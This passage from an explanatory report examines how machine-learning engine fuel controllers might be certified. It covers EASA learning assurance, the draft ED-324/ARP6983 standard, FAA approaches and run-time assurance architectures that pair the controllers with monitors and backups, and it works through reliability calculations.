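One way to replace the missing fifth step is to keep the existing approval process and add a layer that covers data and training. EASA favours this, and so does a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. People from industry, regulators and universities have worked on the committee since 2019. EASA calls the added layer learning assurance. It consists of evidence that the developers found and corrected the errors in their data and training, and that the trained model meets its requirements on new inputs.

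A trained network learns what to do from examples, not from written instructions for each situation. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. If that is right, an inspector who looks only at the finished program is likely to miss important mistakes, because most of them were made earlier, in the data or the training.

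### Where DO-178C breaks down

Suppose a manufacturer trains a small neural network to replace the fan-speed loop. The network takes six inputs (the fan-speed target, the two shaft speeds, the combustor pressure, and the temperature and pressure at the inlet) and outputs a fuel flow. The protection logic downstream is unchanged. The manufacturer uses supervised learning, training the network on pairs of inputs and correct answers. These answers could come from a slow optimisation program that finds the fastest safe response to each throttle movement.

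Each layer of the network calculates

$$h = \max(0,\ Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers coming in, $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets, and the maximum replaces every negative result with zero. With two such layers of 50 units each and a final sum that gives the fuel flow, the network has 2,951 weights and offsets. Training sets all of them.

The first problem with applying DO-178C to a learned controller is writing the requirements. The manufacturer can write high-level ones, for example that the fan must reach its target within five seconds and overshoot by no more than 1%. But levels A to C also call for low-level requirements, and nobody can write those for 2,951 weights. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe the intended behaviour as emerging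 implicitly from training, whereas a conventional project would set it out in a list of "shall" statements.

Traceability fails for the same reason. If weight number 1,204 is 0.37, nobody can name the requirement it serves. Ordinary engine controls are also full of numbers, but each entry in the acceleration table applies to a narrow range of core speeds. An engineer can compare an entry with test-rig data, and changing it affects the engine only in that range. Changing one weight in a network shifts the fuel flow slightly over a large part of the flight envelope.

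The coverage measures also fail, because a network with random weights would score as well as a trained one. The program that runs the network is a few loops that multiply and add, so any input will execute every line. The only decision of interest is whether a sum is negative. The program makes that decision 100 times in each calculation, so a single input will usually produce both outcomes. Since the decision contains just one condition, even MC/DC requires nothing more. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can give 100% coverage.

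How much this matters depends on the assurance level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) goes through the DO-178C objectives for level D and concludes that a neural network can meet them, despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and conventional software development. The worst of these don't arise at level D because it doesn't call for detailed requirements or code coverage.

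They do come up at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the analysis to that level, using deep neural networks that recognise runway signs. It tries an ingenious workaround, treating the trained networks themselves as the low-level requirements and using tests to show that these "requirements" comply with the high-level ones. But the link from the networks back to the high-level requirements is still missing. The study also excluded structural coverage of the network code, because the measure reveals so little about a network. Even so, it presents the sign classifier as certifiable at level C.

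### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the system requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger assemblies. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based cockpit systems, proposed turning the V into a W. In the committee's version, the first V runs down from requirements to data and training, then up through checks on the trained model. The second runs down to the program on the aircraft's computer, then up through tests of the installed system.

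The committee is writing a standard based on this process. SAE calls the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The existing standards for systems, software and hardware still apply to the work before and after the process.

The manufacturer must first decide which parts of the controller go through the W. The committee calls these parts the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, and which developers assure as a single unit. For the fuel-flow controller, this would be the network plus the code that scales the sensor readings before they enter it and converts its output to kilograms per second. The scaling code is included because a mistake in it changes the network's behaviour just as a bad weight does. The manufacturer would still develop the sensor-fault detection, the protection logic and the valve driver as ordinary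 software under DO-178C.

#### Defining where the controller has to work

The developers then define the conditions that the network must handle. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) calls these definitions central to learning assurance. EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which covers the whole system, from the operational design domain, which covers the learned part and describes the conditions in finer detail.

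An aircraft maker might define the operational domain as altitudes up to 12,500 metres and a range of speeds and air temperatures. The network's own domain needs much more detail, including the combinations of shaft speed and combustor pressure that occur while the engine accelerates, the amount of air and power that the aircraft draws off, and the state of the engine from new to worn out. It also has to cover unusual sequences of events, such as a pilot slamming the throttle forward halfway through a deceleration, or restarting an engine that has been cooling for ten minutes at high altitude.

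The manufacturer must also decide what happens when the engine leaves the declared domain. An engineer can examine the formula of a conventional control law for such cases. A network will still produce a fuel flow, but its training gives no reason to trust that value.

#### Getting the data right

Data now partly replace low-level requirements, so they get similar scrutiny. Under the objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024), developers must define how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data have to be, then verify that the data comply. They must also record how they produced each version of the model, from the raw measurements to the final training run, so that an investigator can trace a fault to its origin.

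Complete training data are hard to achieve even for a controller with six inputs. Dividing each input into ten bands gives a million combinations. Many are physically impossible, but someone has to establish which, and the rest still don't record how the engine reached each state. Some of the most important data are also the rarest. Manufacturers don't surge engines more often than they must, so most examples near the stall line would come from a simulation, and the network would be trained on any error in the simulated stall line as if it were correct.

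A photograph of a runway sign has one correct label, such as "27L", but several fuel flows may be acceptable at a given moment. The one chosen as the label depends on how the optimisation program weighed speed of response against temperature and stall margin. Kratz's second search, which added a penalty for temperature, would have produced different labels from the first. Reviewers would therefore have to examine the scoring formula as carefully as a written requirement.

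The developers also divide the data into separate sets for training, tuning and the final test. They would have to assign whole flights, or better, whole engines, to each set, because readings taken a fiftieth of a second apart are almost identical. If one reading went into training and the next into the test, the test would mostly measure how well the controller had memorised its training data.

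#### Training, and showing that it worked

Developers who want credit for the claim that their training software reliably produces safe models have to qualify that software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers that developers rely on the software as little as possible and focus on checking the fixed model it produces.

That check has to show generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs from the declared domain that were absent from the training data. EASA asks for a quantified bound. The simplest kind comes from counting failures. If a frozen model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its true probability of failure $p$ satisfies

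$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For example, suppose the manufacturer tests the fuel-flow network on 3,000 randomly chosen throttle movements and every response stays within tolerance. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the response would fall outside tolerance for fewer than about one movement in 1,000.

The formula is sound, but its conditions are strict. The test movements must occur with the same frequencies as in service. If they come from a simulator, the bound applies only to performance in the simulator. If the model fails and the developers retrain it, they need fresh test data, because the old set has influenced the design. Theoretical bounds based on the training data and the model's complexity don't need a separate test set, but for neural networks they are often too loose to be useful. EASA has funded the MLEAP research project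 partly to find practical methods.

A fuel controller also needs tests that a sign reader doesn't, because its mistakes affect its later inputs. If it commands slightly too much fuel, the shafts speed up, and the network then receives inputs that the optimisation program would never have produced. Small errors can build up in this way until the engine reaches conditions missing from the training data. A low average error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the network will control an engine well, and the manufacturer would have to run it in a loop with an engine model and then with a real engine.

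Developers must also show that the model is robust, meaning that noise and small disturbances don't cause large changes in its output and that it behaves acceptably in abnormal conditions. If a 0.1% flicker in the core-speed reading changed the commanded fuel flow by 5%, the controller would fail no matter how good its average performance was.

EASA also expects an explanation of how the model reaches its results. Pilots never see individual fuel commands, so for this controller the explanation would be mainly for engineers and investigators. Where the model can't be fully understood, EASA expects extra safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

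#### Checking that the installed model is the trained one

Developers train networks on powerful computers, using libraries that they would not put in an aircraft. The FADEC's processor is less powerful, and the network may have to use less precise numbers to run on it. Suppose an engineer stores the network's fuel flow output with 8 bits over a range of 0 to 2 kilograms per second. The smallest step is then about 0.008 kilograms per second, which is nearly 8% of an idle fuel flow of 0.1 kilograms per second. A controller that ran smoothly in training could now make the engine's speed oscillate at idle.

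EASA therefore requires developers to document every transformation between the trained model and the installed one, and to show that none degrades the model's behaviour. The ordinary software standard can establish that the code correctly implements the description the programmers received. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it cannot establish at the level of a single item that the implementation still behaves like the trained model, so developers have to check this after integration. If the manufacturer later changes the processor, it must work out which evidence to produce again.

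### The limits of the draft standard

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides that the committee presented to the FAA in August 2025, describes the scope of the standard's seventh draft. The first issue covers models that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze, for functions up to level C. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment assigns a higher level. It leaves out cybersecurity and human factors, which the committee has given to other groups.

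EASA sets nearly the same limit. Because operating experience is limited and accepted assurance techniques are lacking, it will initially accept only applications whose learned constituents contain no level A or B items and were trained offline by supervised learning. It also refuses to lower a learned component's level merely because the component is a small part of a larger system.

These limits exclude the fuel-flow controller on an ordinary jet, where control software is normally level A. But the FAA's minimum for piston-engine control software is level C, so the draft standard could in principle cover a frozen, supervised fuel controller for a light aircraft's piston engine, if the aircraft maker and the regulator agreed that level C was enough.

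The restriction on learning methods also excludes some of the engine controllers that researchers have studied. Kratz's table-switching algorithm falls outside the draft both because it uses reinforcement learning and because it continues to learn in service. The ramjet controller that DeBoskey and colleagues simulated also adapts as it runs. Grasev's models are closer to the permitted kind because they stay fixed after fitting, although the optimiser that uses them would need its own assurance.

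Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, is difficult for this approach because the program is trained with that reward rather than with correct answers a reviewer could check. A reviewer of Kratz's algorithm would have to judge whether its rewards and penalties reflect what the engine needs, and whether the simulated accelerations covered enough situations for the algorithm to learn it.

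### Where the rules stand

The committee has not kept to its timetable. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation that August. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard, and a study of what the standard would need for this is due in June 2027.

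EASA had worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rulemaking, and so far it has. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which set out general specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to come later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, which will adapt the specifications to particular parts of aviation, was also still to come.

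The proposal classifies systems by how much they do without a person, on a scale separate from assurance levels A to E. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems can act under human oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. A learned fuel-flow controller seems to belong in level 3, because the pilot asks for thrust and never approves a fuel command. NPA 2025-07 covers only levels 1 and 2.

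EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems to the guidance. The consultation closed on 12 August. This is the first EASA guidance to cover controllers trained by trial and error, but it is a draft of non-binding guidance and does not change the rules. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the opening chapters, training scenarios should be correct, complete and representative under the draft, much as training data should be under Issue 02. The summary also describes a possible one-level reduction in assurance for systems that make flying safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic.

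| Document | Status | Learning methods | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, seventh draft | Unpublished in late October 2026 | Supervised, frozen before use | Assurance level C at most |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Mainly supervised, offline | AI levels 1 and 2; no level A or B items at first |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed March 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised | AI levels 1 and 2 |
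| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning | Adds AI level 3 |

### A cruise-altitude adviser at level D

Meanwhile, the FAA has agreed on how one company can certify a neural network, without waiting for a general standard. It prefers to settle new questions in individual projects and write broader guidance afterwards. It settles these questions through issue papers, in which the FAA and an applicant record a problem that existing guidance doesn't cover and agree on how to resolve it.

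Collins Aerospace, which makes avionics, proposed a function called Recommended Cruise Level. It suggests the best cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. An existing algorithm could do this but needed a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function is level D, where an error has at most a minor effect.

*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports a panel discussion at which Kyle Ford of Collins explained that the company chose the adviser to test the certification path, and that it offered pilots nothing new. Collins began with a white paper describing the network's design and operating domain, how the data was collected and the network trained, and the test results that showed the network met its requirements. It then worked with the FAA for more than a year. Collins froze the network after training, so the same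 input always gives the same output.

The result was an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q, which sets out an agreed means of compliance. It applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network, even though the network was only one component of a larger piece of software.

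This is a real precedent, and the evidence Collins supplied looks much like learning assurance, although the FAA arrived at it differently. But it proves rather little for an engine controller. At level D, Collins did not face the traceability and coverage problems that the runway-sign study had at level C. Collins also had an older algorithm that could presumably supply the right answer for any input. And a bad altitude suggestion wastes some fuel if the pilot accepts it, whereas a bad fuel command reaches the protection logic before anyone could notice it.

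The nearest candidate for approval at level C is a Daedalean system that uses cameras to detect other aircraft. It has a version for aeroplanes, PilotEye, and one for helicopters, Ailumina Vista. The FAA and EASA have been reviewing it together. AIN (2025) reported in June 2025 that the company was well on its way to certifying both versions at that level. In October 2025 AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Neither version appears to have gained approval since. Aerospace Testing International reports that Destinus, a Dutch-based company with a large defence business, has since bought Daedalean and says the civil work will continue.

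### Does a good process give a good controller?

The FAA's main objection to the draft standard is that it concentrates on how developers build a model and doesn't sufficiently cover the model they install. For example, a team could define its domain, document every data set, separate its test data properly and keep perfect records, but use an engine simulator that puts the stall line slightly too high. The network would learn to use margin that real engines don't have, and it would pass the tests because they use the same simulator. An auditor who checked the records against the plan would find nothing wrong.

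The FAA would rather have applicants set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input, and show that the deployed system meets them. Speaking for Collins, Ford similarly told the panel that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technique it uses.

The committee answered the objection in its August 2025 slides. SAE International and EUROCAE point out that the manufacturer must still carry out the usual functional hazard assessment alongside the process, and that system-level requirements still govern the model's performance and the quality of its data. The number of objectives that apply depends on the effect of a failure. The constituent's boundary rules keep the new technology contained, and because learning in service is excluded, the model that flies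 is the same one that was tested. The committee argues that an installed model is like any other software, and that whether it qualifies depends on whether it meets its requirements. The slides even equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error.

Some of this reply is convincing. Learning assurance already includes tests on independent data, a bound on the failure rate and a comparison of the trained and installed models, which all check the product. But those checks depend on knowledge of the process, because a score of 99.9% means little until someone knows where the test cases came from, whether any of them leaked into training, and which conditions they leave out. Testing the finished network in the faulty simulator would not reveal the simulator's error, but an engineer who asked how the team had validated its stall data against a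 real compressor might well find it. Even the Collins agreement, which came out of the FAA's approach, relies partly on an account of the data and the training.

The rest of the reply is weaker. The cap at level C is sensible because it limits the damage if learning assurance misses errors, but it isn't evidence that learning assurance finds them. Calling a deployed model either correct or incorrect also doesn't explain how anyone would tell which it is. The fuel-flow network has to be correct over a continuous range of conditions, which no test set can cover completely.

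DO-178C has the same weakness in principle, since it also relies largely on a disciplined process as evidence that the software is sound. Regulators accept this evidence because software built that way has been in service for decades. Learning assurance has no comparable record, and the committee has not yet agreed on any guidance for the assurance level that turbine-engine controls normally require.

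## The case for relying on a trusted backup controller

Run-time assurance (RTA) makes safety depend less on how well the learned controller was trained. A trusted monitor checks the controller while the engine runs. If the controller is about to do something dangerous, a switch transfers control of the engine to a trusted backup.

Safety depends on the fuel that reaches the combustor, so a bad command does no harm if something stops it first. If the monitor always acts in time and the backup can always bring the engine back to a safe condition, an error in the network can at worst reduce performance. The monitor, switch and backup can all be ordinary software with written requirements and traceable code, which engineers know how to develop to level A. The network would then not need level A, and nobody would have to explain what each of its weights is for.

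The protection also applies regardless of where the error came from. Schierman and colleagues point out that it covers design flaws as well as coding mistakes. For a learned controller, that would include wrong labels, gaps in the training data and a poor conversion to 8-bit numbers.

Aviation already accepts a similar arrangement for brakes. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) quotes FAA guidance on small aeroplanes that have both electronic and mechanical brakes. These aeroplanes normally use the electronic brakes because they perform better, but only the mechanical brakes meet all the requirements. The FAA therefore counts the mechanical brakes as the primary system, even though they serve only as a backup. A manufacturer could likewise let a learned controller run the engine nearly all the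 time and rely on the backup to meet the requirements.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The idea began as a way to upgrade software safely. In the 1990s Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh, Danbing Seto and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which let engineers test a new controller on a running system. One version had three controllers: an experimental one with untested features, a thoroughly tested baseline, and a safety controller used only for recovery. If the experimental controller brought the system to the edge of the region from which the safety controller could recover it, the safety controller took over and returned the system to a state the baseline could handle.

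These controllers often ran on a single processor, so one fault in the processor or its operating system could disable all of them. A later version, System-Level Simplex, moved the monitor and the safety controller to separate hardware. Newer variants include *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which is intended for autonomous systems.

Barron Associates, a research company in Virginia, proposed run-time assurance as a way to certify aircraft controls that adapt in flight. Its researchers envisioned a wrapper that surrounds the untrusted software and lets only safe commands out. In a three-year programme for the US Air Force, they extended this to several layers of control, from the control surfaces of one aircraft up to mission planning for a fleet. The layers affect one another. For example, if the lowest one falls back to a slower controller, the guidance system above it may have to keep the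 aircraft further from other aircraft. The company later worked with NASA on the turbofan simulations that Schierman and colleagues describe.

In 2017 the standards body ASTM published F3269-17, which covers methods of bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". Under the standard, the complex function normally flies the aircraft, and simpler recovery functions take over when a monitor finds a problem. Peterson and colleagues consider this too narrow, because a designer might also want a certified controller for normal flight and an adaptive one as a last resort after severe damage. At the time of their study, the FAA office for small aeroplanes was drafting its own policy and told applicants to consult it before proposing run-time assurance.

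### Which parts need full assurance

In the fuel-flow example, the trained network is the untrusted part. The monitor reads the sensors and checks whether the engine is getting too close to a condition from which the backup couldn't recover. The switch sends the engine either the network's command or the backup's. The backup could be a conventional controller of fan speed or engine pressure ratio. Schierman and colleagues recommend running it all the time in "shadow mode", so that its stored values are up to date and the engine doesn't lurch when the backup takes over.

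Everything except the network needs the full assurance level of the function it protects. This includes the code that prepares the sensor readings, since even a perfect monitor will make wrong decisions if it gets a wrong speed reading. It also includes the operating system, which has to stop the untrusted program from overwriting the monitor's memory or using up its processing time.

The study by Peterson and colleagues shows how this works out in a design. NASA and the FAA funded it jointly. It concerns an imaginary electric air taxi that takes off vertically and carries a pilot and four passengers. The untrusted software lands the aircraft automatically. The backup is the control law for manual flight with the stick in neutral, which brings the aircraft to a hover. The study assigns levels under the American rules for small aeroplanes, and then under stricter ones such as those EASA applies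 to commercial air taxis:

| Software | Small-aeroplane rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | C | A |
| Sensor input processing | C | A |
| Monitor | C | A |
| Backup control | C | A |
| Management of modes and redundancy | C | A |
| Output processing | C | A |
| Automatic landing (untrusted) | D | D |

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) try to avoid having to verify the backup controller in advance. They replace that verification with checks while the system is running, and prove that the architecture is safe even if both controllers sometimes produce unsafe commands. In one case study, neural networks keep groups of simulated F-16 fighters from colliding. Run-time checking widens the choice of backup, but the system's safety then depends on the check and the aircraft model it uses.

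### When the monitor has to act

A monitor that waits until the engine is in danger has waited too long, because the backup needs time to work. The Air Force programme dealt with this by defining three safety regions, each inside the one before:

- Type I contains every state that the designers have defined as safe, with a margin for errors in their models and sensors.
- Type II contains the states from which the backup can bring the system to a chosen recovery condition within a time $T$, without leaving Type I on the way.
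- Type III contains the states from which nothing the untrusted controller does in the next $\tau$ seconds can take the system out of Type II.

The monitor checks the state at intervals shorter than $\tau$ and switches to the backup as soon as it finds the system outside Type III. In a made-up example, a rotor must stay below 104% of its normal maximum speed. The fuel valve takes time to close, so the speed may rise by another 0.6 percentage points after a switch. The backup must therefore take over by 103.4%. If the network's worst possible command could add 0.1 percentage points between two checks, the monitor has to switch at 103.3%.

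Type III accounts for every command the untrusted controller could give, so its guarantee doesn't depend on what the network has learned. A manufacturer could therefore retrain the network and keep the same monitor. However, the monitor sometimes takes control when the network would have behaved well.

Drawing the regions is harder when several limits interact. In the air-taxi study, the backup has two seconds to bring the aircraft to a hover. But if the aircraft is descending quickly towards a wall, braking that hard could put it into a vortex ring state, in which the rotors sink into their own disturbed air and lose lift. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup early enough for a gentler stop. The limits for this state come from a model based on more than 50 experiments with helicopters and tiltrotors. According to the study, engineers would have to validate the model for an aircraft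 with so many rotors.

### Filtering each command

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, contrast switching with a more gradual method called active set invariance filtering. The filter leaves the untrusted controller in charge, passes on its safe commands and changes the unsafe ones as little as possible. For a single fuel command, one common form is

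$$u = \arg\min_{v}\,(v-u_{net})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,v) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $u_{net}$ is the fuel flow that the network asks for, $v$ is any flow the filter could choose instead, and $u$ is the one it sends on. The state of the engine is $x$. The function $h$ measures the distance to a limit and is positive on the safe side, and $\dot h$ is its rate of change. The condition lets the engine approach the limit, but more and more slowly as it gets closer.

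Suppose the limit is 15,000 revolutions per minute, the shaft is turning at 14,800 and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The filter then lets the shaft speed up by at most 400 revolutions per minute each second. If the network's command would speed it up by 700, the filter reduces the fuel flow to the level that gives 400. At 14,950, it allows at most 100.

The filter has only one command to adjust, so it clips that command, much as the protection logic in an ordinary FADEC does. This is why Schierman and colleagues treat the existing protection logic as the safety-critical part of their architecture. But neither the filter nor that logic can correct a wrong command that is within every limit. If the pilot pushes the throttle forward for take-off and the network keeps commanding idle fuel, the shaft speeds and temperatures all stay safe, but the aircraft runs out of runway. An engine therefore needs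 a switch as well. Schierman and colleagues add one, with diagnostics that check for poor performance by the advanced controller. They classify these diagnostics as performance-critical, which seems too mild a label for an aircraft on take-off.

A filter must also find an acceptable command in every cycle. If avoiding a stall requires less fuel and avoiding a flame-out requires more, there may be no acceptable command, so the designers have to show in advance that one always exists.

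### How one system can contain different assurance levels

The usual guide to developing aircraft systems, ARP4754B, allows parts of one system to have different assurance levels if they are independent. Engineers start from a serious failure and list the combinations of errors that could cause it. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a set of slides from an FAA conference, calls each combination a functional failure set. If a network error can cause a catastrophe by itself, the set has one member and the network needs level A. If a catastrophe requires both a network error and a monitor failure, the set has two members, and the assurance requirement can be divided between the network and the monitor.

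The previous edition, ARP4754A, set out which combinations were acceptable for two independent members:

| Worst effect | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One at A, the other at C or higher | Both at B |
| Hazardous | One at B, the other at D or higher | Both at C |

Neither member may have a lower level than its own errors would require if they occurred alone. According to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, level assignment now has its own appendix in ARP4761A, the companion guide on safety assessment. The firm's *ARP4754B Explained* describes the core development principles as unchanged, so these combinations probably still apply, but a manufacturer would need to check them against the appendix.

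For a turbine engine, this suggests a monitor and backup at level A and a network at level C, the highest level that the draft standard on learning assurance covers. The two approaches could therefore be combined, with the architecture lowering the network's level to C and learning assurance supplying the evidence for that level. Assigning two members to level B instead would not help, because the draft does not cover level B.

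The air-taxi study's combination of levels A and D is harder to justify. If an error in the automatic landing software and a failure of its monitor could together cause a crash, ARP4754A would require at least level C for the landing software. Peterson and colleagues allow for designs that claim no certification credit for the untrusted part, and in their view its level then hardly matters, but a regulator might not agree that the monitor makes that software irrelevant.

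Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA refuses to lower a learned component's level merely because it sits in a larger system, which may also be an obstacle. Read literally, this position allows a lower level if the manufacturer can show that an independent monitor contains the component's errors. But the manufacturer would have to persuade EASA that the monitor is independent, and simply including one in the design would not be enough.

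### What the NASA study compared

Peterson and colleagues tried to measure how much work run-time assurance saves. They designed the air taxi's controls twice, once conventionally and once with a monitor, and counted the software assurance activities that each version needed:

| Case | Conventional | With run-time assurance |
|---|---|---|
| First approval, small-aeroplane rules | 880 | 848 |
| First approval, stricter rules | 1,024 | 983 |
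| Later update to the automatic landing, stricter rules | 464 | 60 |

The saving on the first approval is only about 4%. The conventional design runs a copy of the landing software in each of two computing lanes, and the tables behind the totals list 55 activities at level C for each copy. The other design replaces one copy with a monitor, which also needs 55 activities. The remaining copy drops to level D, where it needs 23, so the whole saving is 32 activities.

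The approach makes updates easier, because developers can change the untrusted software without repeating the work on the monitor and backup. An operator could also collect data on how the advanced controller behaves in service and use it to support certification at a higher level later. This may be the best argument for the approach, since learned controllers have no service record and a monitor would let operators build one at less risk.

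The counts are a poor guide to cost because they treat every activity as equal. The authors concluded that defining the monitor's boundaries would take substantial effort, but left estimating that effort to later research. They also left open how to prove that the boundaries are correct, and excluded the certification of the sensors that detect obstacles. Two of the four authors came from Barron Associates, which had been developing run-time assurance for years.

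The study also assumed a highly trained pilot. Its backup only has to stop the aircraft in mid-air, after which the pilot can land it. A jet pilot can't take over from a FADEC in that way, so a backup engine controller would have to control the engine until the aircraft landed.

### An argument for a military certificate

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, asked whether a filter could help a neural network satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. Under those criteria, an aircraft is usually considered safe if engineers have verified the controller and the vehicle. With a filter, engineers verify a simpler set of properties for the controller and the vehicle, plus a set for the filter.

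The paper reviews two sections of the handbook and identifies two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet. One requires an evaluation showing that the software doesn't contribute to hazards. The other requires a plan to verify every function of the system. For these criteria, the paper presents an assurance argument, a tree of claims in which each claim rests on smaller claims or on evidence.

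The main claim is that the filter's commands keep the vehicle within its safety limits even when the network's output is unsafe. The argument works like a proof by induction. If the vehicle is within its limits now, the filter can find a command that keeps it there at the next step, and at every step after that. To support this, the manufacturer needs a correct model of the vehicle, a correctly derived function for each limit, and an analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all the limits together.

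Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence that a manufacturer would have to supply, although their breakdown by type adds up to 54. Mathematical analyses are the largest group, and much of the rest is simulations and expert reviews. The list shows how much work replaces direct verification of the network.

But the argument is a list of evidence to collect for an abstract design, not for a particular vehicle. It assumes that the vehicle carries out the filter's commands correctly, and the paper leaves hardware failures to the handbook's standard methods. The argument only partly meets the criterion on hazards, because a filter covers only the hazards its limits describe. The paper also lacks other important sections, including those on vehicle control, because its authors ran out of time.

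### How good the monitor and backup must be

A short calculation shows how much a monitor and backup can achieve. Let $r$ be the rate at which the learned controller makes dangerous errors, $m$ the probability that the monitor misses one, and $b$ the probability that the backup fails to recover after a switch. The rate of hazardous events is then

$$\lambda = r\,\bigl(m + (1-m)\,b\bigr)$$

The first term in the brackets covers errors that the monitor misses, and the second covers errors that the monitor catches but the backup fails to handle. Suppose the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one in 100, and the backup fails once in 10,000 attempts. Dangerous errors would then go uncorrected about 0.00001 times per hour, or once in 99,000 hours, which is roughly 100 times less often than with the network alone. That rate would still use up the whole allowance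 for loss of thrust control on a turbine engine, leaving nothing for hardware faults.

The usual target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours, which is far harder to reach:

| $m$ | $b$ | Hazardous events per hour, with $r$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 in 5 million |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 1 in a billion |

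Even a perfect monitor would leave the rate 100 times too high unless the backup also improved. To reach the target, $m + b$ can't exceed about one in a million. To show by test, with 95% confidence, that $m$ is as low as one in 2 million, the monitor would have to catch 6 million dangerous errors without missing any.

A more reliable network would make the task easier. Regulators would probably demand one anyway, because this network would cause about 20 times as many transfers to a reduced-capability backup as they accept. If its error rate fell to the accepted one per 20,000 hours, $m$ and $b$ could add up to one in 50,000. But the manufacturer would then need evidence that the network is that reliable, and run-time assurance was supposed to make such evidence less important.

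The formula also assumes independence, meaning that whatever causes the network's error does not make the monitor or the backup more likely to fail. If one in every 1,000 of the network's errors came from a bad sensor reading that also made the monitor miss the error, $m$ could not fall below 0.001, however good the monitor's code was.

Developing the monitor to level A would not supply a value for $m$ either, since a software level implies no failure rate.

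## The case for checking the trained controller itself

The FAA's objection to the draft standard suggests that a manufacturer could provide a different kind of evidence by freezing the network, treating it as a finished part and establishing what it does. Pham (2025), in the slides *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, divides responsibility along these lines. The people who write the training software are responsible for learning assurance, the model's developers for its behaviour, the implementers for the software on board, and the applicant for the safety of the aircraft. Pham is the FAA's chief scientific adviser on AI, but the slides give an engineer's view, not official policy.

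The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes a trained model as "just a mathematical function". On this view, the manufacturer gets approval by showing first that the function is right, and then that the software on board computes it. The FAA calls the second step entirely traditional. That is a little optimistic, because 8-bit rounding can distort the fuel flow at idle.

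This approach works only for what the FAA calls "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service. "Learning" AI, such as Kratz's table-switching algorithm, has no finished version to check, and the FAA expected it to remain a research topic for more than three years. The roadmap also lists three uses of AI to study first. One is a network that replaces equations too slow to solve in flight. The fuel-flow network fits this description fairly well, because it replaces a slow optimisation program.

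### Six characteristics of a trained model

The roadmap doesn't list the properties that a model should have. Bezzecchi and colleagues report six that the FAA has described at meetings with industry:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the fuel-flow network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | The gap between its fuel flows and the optimiser's |
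| Behaviour | The outputs inside the declared domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Its command at 13,000 metres, if the domain ends at 12,500 |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | The average error on engines left out of training |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that fewer than one throttle movement in 1,000 goes wrong |
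| Sensitivity | The change in output when an input changes slightly | The change in fuel when the core-speed reading flickers by 0.1% |
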